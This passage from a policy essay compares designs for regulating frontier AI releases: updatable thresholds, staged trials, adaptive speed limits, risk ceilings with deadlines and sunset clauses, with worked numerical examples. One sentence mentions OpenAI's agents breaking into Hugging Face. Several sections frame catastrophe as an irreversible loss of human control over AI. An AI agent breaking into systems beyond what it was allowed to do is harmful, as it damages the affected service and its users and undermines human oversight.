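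An updatable threshold lowers b, the chance that the legal instrument no longer works when the government needs it. If b falls from 15% to 5% and the chances of the other two obstacles stay at 15%, s falls from 0.39 to 0.31. That is below one third, so the government should now allow the release instead of holding the model back. A government that can keep its definitions up to date can therefore let more models through.

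However, an agency can change only what the law lets it change. The EU's AI Act lets regulators decide much of what counts as a model with systemic risk, but the statute itself attaches the duties to models, not companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one and taken on all the duties that come with it.

Delegation also moves an important decision away from elected politicians. SB 1047 had a more flexible definition at first, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure small companies. An agency could later take that reassurance away. The US Supreme Court has limited how much Congress may delegate. As a compromise, the legislature could set a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and let the agency move the threshold within it. But the range itself would go out of date if efficiency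 improved faster than expected.

### Testing on a few users before deciding

Economists often prefer taxing a harmful activity to restricting it, because a company that has to pay for the harm will weigh it against its profits. Guerreiro and colleagues show why a tax can fail when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator cannot tell by how much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would earn a company 8 and do 30 in damage if the model is harmful. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 30% and expects 9 in damage, so it would rather stop the release. A law makes the company pay for any damage afterwards, but the company puts the chance of harm at 10%, expects to pay only 3, and releases the model. The law deters the company even less if it would go bankrupt before paying in full.

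The regulator could instead charge the expected damage of 9 in advance, which would stop this release whatever the company believed. Charging in advance works less well for a trial with a limited number of users. An optimistic company expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it will choose a larger trial than the regulator wants. To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic companies more, and they would then pretend to be pessimistic.

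Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a rule in two stages. If the risk is low enough, the regulator permits a full release at once. Otherwise it limits the number of users in a trial, looks at the results, and then either approves the full release or orders the company to withdraw the AI model. The regulator doesn't need to know what any company believes, because every developer in the paper's economic model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and will run the largest trial permitted.

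The best size for the trial depends on how much the regulator expects to gain from the results. Suppose a trial on 10% of the population is certain to be informative, and a smaller one is informative with a probability equal to the square root of its size relative to that 10%. Let G be the expected future gain per person from deciding with the results in hand, divided by the expected loss per user during the trial. Their formula then gives a trial on

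(5G)² × 10%

of the population, up to a maximum of 10%. If G is 0.1, the trial should cover 2.5% of the population and has a one-half chance of being informative. If G is 0.05, it should cover only about 0.6%.

Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products on a limited number of customers, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Claude Mythos, whose release Anthropic voluntarily restricted in April 2026. They recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks.

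The weakest assumption is that the regulator can reverse the first stage. Guerreiro and colleagues assume the second period does not count when a release is irreversible, so their rule becomes a choice between allowing and forbidding the model based on average outcomes. This goes too far, because a regulator that cannot undo a trial can still refuse to expand it. In the release example, a trial on a tenth of users was worth 7.6, compared with 4 for a full release, even though nobody could recall the trial users' copies. But the trial has to stay small, which a company can ensure only for a closed model.

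The rule is also best only according to the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator that is too pessimistic will make trials too small to learn much and then refuse models that would have done no harm. The second stage works like a licence, which is one of the rules most likely to become hard to change.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* combines learning by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, with learning by doing, as in Gans's. A company decides in each period how far to expand a technology, and it cannot reverse an expansion. The company tends to expand too fast because it doesn't bear society's full loss if the technology turns out to be harmful, or because it gets more than its share of the gains. It may also know things the regulator does not.

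Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is a cap on how far the company may expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has. The company pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. As evidence arrives, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it unchanged.

In the release example, the right cap depends on which of the two kinds of learning is available. If time alone reveals whether the model is harmful, the first-period cap should be zero. If only use reveals this and a tenth of users is enough, the cap should be a tenth of users. In both cases the regulator should remove the cap in the second period if the model proves harmless. If neither use nor time will reveal anything, there should be no cap.

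The first of the two theorems shows that, when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, no other system of taxes or limits guarantees a better worst-case outcome. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator cannot do better than the path it would have chosen itself. If the company knows more and chooses to stay below the cap, it probably has bad news or expects some. Because the company wants to expand more than is best for society, a slowdown it chooses is good for society too.

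The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Other systems, such as a cap combined with payments that fall as the company expands, can offer the same guarantee when the regulator announces them. But the regulator would later do better by making these payments level, so that the company was no longer pushed to continue. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive cap is the only system that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. This makes it more believable than a policy the regulator would later want to change.

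*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why a hard limit can be better than a tax. In the worst case under a tax, the company learns nothing for a while, then takes each further month without a disaster as a sign of safety. It stays just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. The resulting losses have no upper bound in the paper's model.

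A regulator can adjust a cap only as fast as it learns, so the cap depends on the kind of expertise that Winter and Bullock want governments to build. A regulator without that expertise would either leave the cap too low for years or raise it without good reason. The model also includes only one company, with perfect enforcement, and leaves out foreign rivals that may expand faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not determine where the cap should be, and they leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. They suggest that governments may still be some way from needing any such policy. In hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause seems premature to them, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

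### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government that slows AI down can keep two promises it may want to make. The first is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is a deadline that limits how late each new level of capability may arrive. Such a deadline keeps r low because the slowdown cannot go on indefinitely.

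Both promises depend on how productive safety research is. Stronger models are more dangerous, so a developer needs enough safety knowledge to bring the risk below the ceiling before it builds them. This takes a few months if safety research is productive, but it may take many years if the research is weak, and then the developer will miss the deadline. The regulator has to write the rule before it knows how productive the research is.

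Gan's numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three companies combined. The deadline allows a 12-month delay, so developers have 30 months in all.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. In the scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months even if safety research gets all of the computing power. The developer therefore needs at least

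ln(57) / 0.236 = 17.2 months

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth in safety knowledge. That fits into 30 months. But if safety research were only half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises. The lowest productivity at which both could hold is 17.2/30, or 57% of the value in the scenario.

In practice the requirement is higher, because the developer also needs computing power to build the models. Gan proposes that the developer spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the full-speed schedule a year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so development will need only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. Under this plan, the developer can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the scenario's value.

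At that minimum, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This slightly understates the benefit, because the 75% figure is based on more productive safety research than the 8% figure. Customers lose all the value of AI services for the first two years, but this is 13% of the five-year total because the services are worth much more later. If research is as productive as in the scenario, a version of the plan with seven and a half months of initial safety work loses only 4.1% of the five-year value.

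The total chance of catastrophe under the plan is only 8% mainly because the risk is far below the ceiling most of the time. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total would be about 77%. A law that contained only the ceiling would therefore allow a much higher chance of catastrophe than 8%.

Gan stresses that his inputs are "not estimates". Most are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. He derives the productivity of safety research from the group's view that a system of outside risk assessments would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Equating this system with a one-year pause is Gan's own assumption. AI researchers in surveys put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though not for the same period. Using a lower figure does not change the minimum productivity, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

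The answer also changes if current safety research is of little use for later models. If half of what researchers learn loses its value as capability rises, the plan works only if research is more productive than the scenario assumes. Pausing later may then be better, when stronger models can help with the research. In one variant, a year-long pause works best if it starts after about nine months, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% if the pause comes first. However, a late pause cannot make up for exceeding the ceiling before the pause begins.

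Someone would also have to measure the monthly risk, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. A regulator that cannot show that safety research is productive enough cannot promise both a predictable delay and a ceiling on risk. It can fix how developers use their computing power, which makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, or it can keep the ceiling and accept an open-ended delay, which brings back the problem of a pause that never ends.

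### Paying now for the ability to slow down later

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can both be read as proposals for companies and governments to prepare now so that they have the option to slow down together later. Gan cites Amodei's argument that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing.

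The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026): outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

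Outside evaluators cost far less than a pause, and they are useful even if nobody ever slows down, because they can find problems that a company has missed. They could also help companies verify that their rivals are waiting. But the option to slow down is worth little unless somebody uses it, and evaluators cannot by themselves make a company stop. That would take a law, or an agreement that companies would lose a lot by breaking. Amodei's first step therefore raises q, but any effect on s depends on the other two steps.

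### Rules that expire

A simpler way to lower r is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The clause prevents an unnecessary rule from staying in force because the legislature does nothing, but a necessary rule may lapse for the same reason.

Suppose that in the release example the legislature is certain to know by the second period whether the model is harmful, but fails to act on this with probability x. If a hold continues until the legislature lifts it, a harmless model stays blocked with probability x, and the hold is worth 8(1 − x). If the hold has a sunset clause, meaning it expires unless renewed, a harmless model is always released, but a harmful one is also released with probability x, and the hold is worth 8 − 6x. When x is 15%, the first hold is worth 6.8 and the second 7.1, so the sunset clause is slightly better. It would be worse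 if a harmful model did more than 40 in damage instead of 30. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules against moderate harms better than rules against catastrophes.

American surveillance law shows what can happen when a law's expiry date arrives. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, with 16 provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress held hearings and added some safeguards, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two let the government demand business records, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The provision expired in March 2020 because Congress could not agree on another renewal.

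In 2006 Congress mostly confirmed what it had already done. The expiry date led to a real change in 2015, when there was new evidence and many people cared about the issue. The power lapsed in 2020 because lawmakers could not agree, which is little evidence of whether it was still useful. The federal ban on assault weapons had also lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. A sunset clause makes a review more likely but does not guarantee one, so it works best with reporting duties that give the legislature something to review.

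The risk of an accidental lapse is considerable in the United States, where *Radical Optionality* notes that only 27 bills became law in 2023. A legislature could reduce the risk by letting a rule continue for a few months while an agency completes a review, or by requiring a vote on renewal. It could also give parts of a law different expiry dates. A pause or a licence refusal should probably expire within months, while reporting duties could run for years.

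### Effects on s, r and q

The table gives the likely direction of each effect. The entries are rough judgments because no government has yet tried most of these designs on frontier AI.

| Design | s: a harmful release stays | r: a hold gets stuck | q: the truth is known in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical optionality | Lower, if the government also has the power to act | Little change, unless officials overuse new powers | Higher |
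| Thresholds that an agency can update | Lower | Lower if the agency also relaxes them | No direct effect |
| Trial, then approval or withdrawal | Lower for closed models, little help for open ones | Possibly higher, as with a licence | Higher for harms that a few users reveal |
| Adaptive speed limit | Lower, because less of the technology is in use when bad news arrives | Low if the regulator learns quickly | Higher, through both use and time |
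| Risk ceiling with a deadline | Lower, if safety research is productive enough | Low, because the deadline limits the delay | Higher, if assessors can measure the risk |
| Preparing to slow down together | Lower only if companies or governments then act | Depends on how the slowdown ends | Higher, through outside evaluators |
| Sunset clause | No direct effect, but a hold on a harmful model may lapse | Lower | No direct effect |
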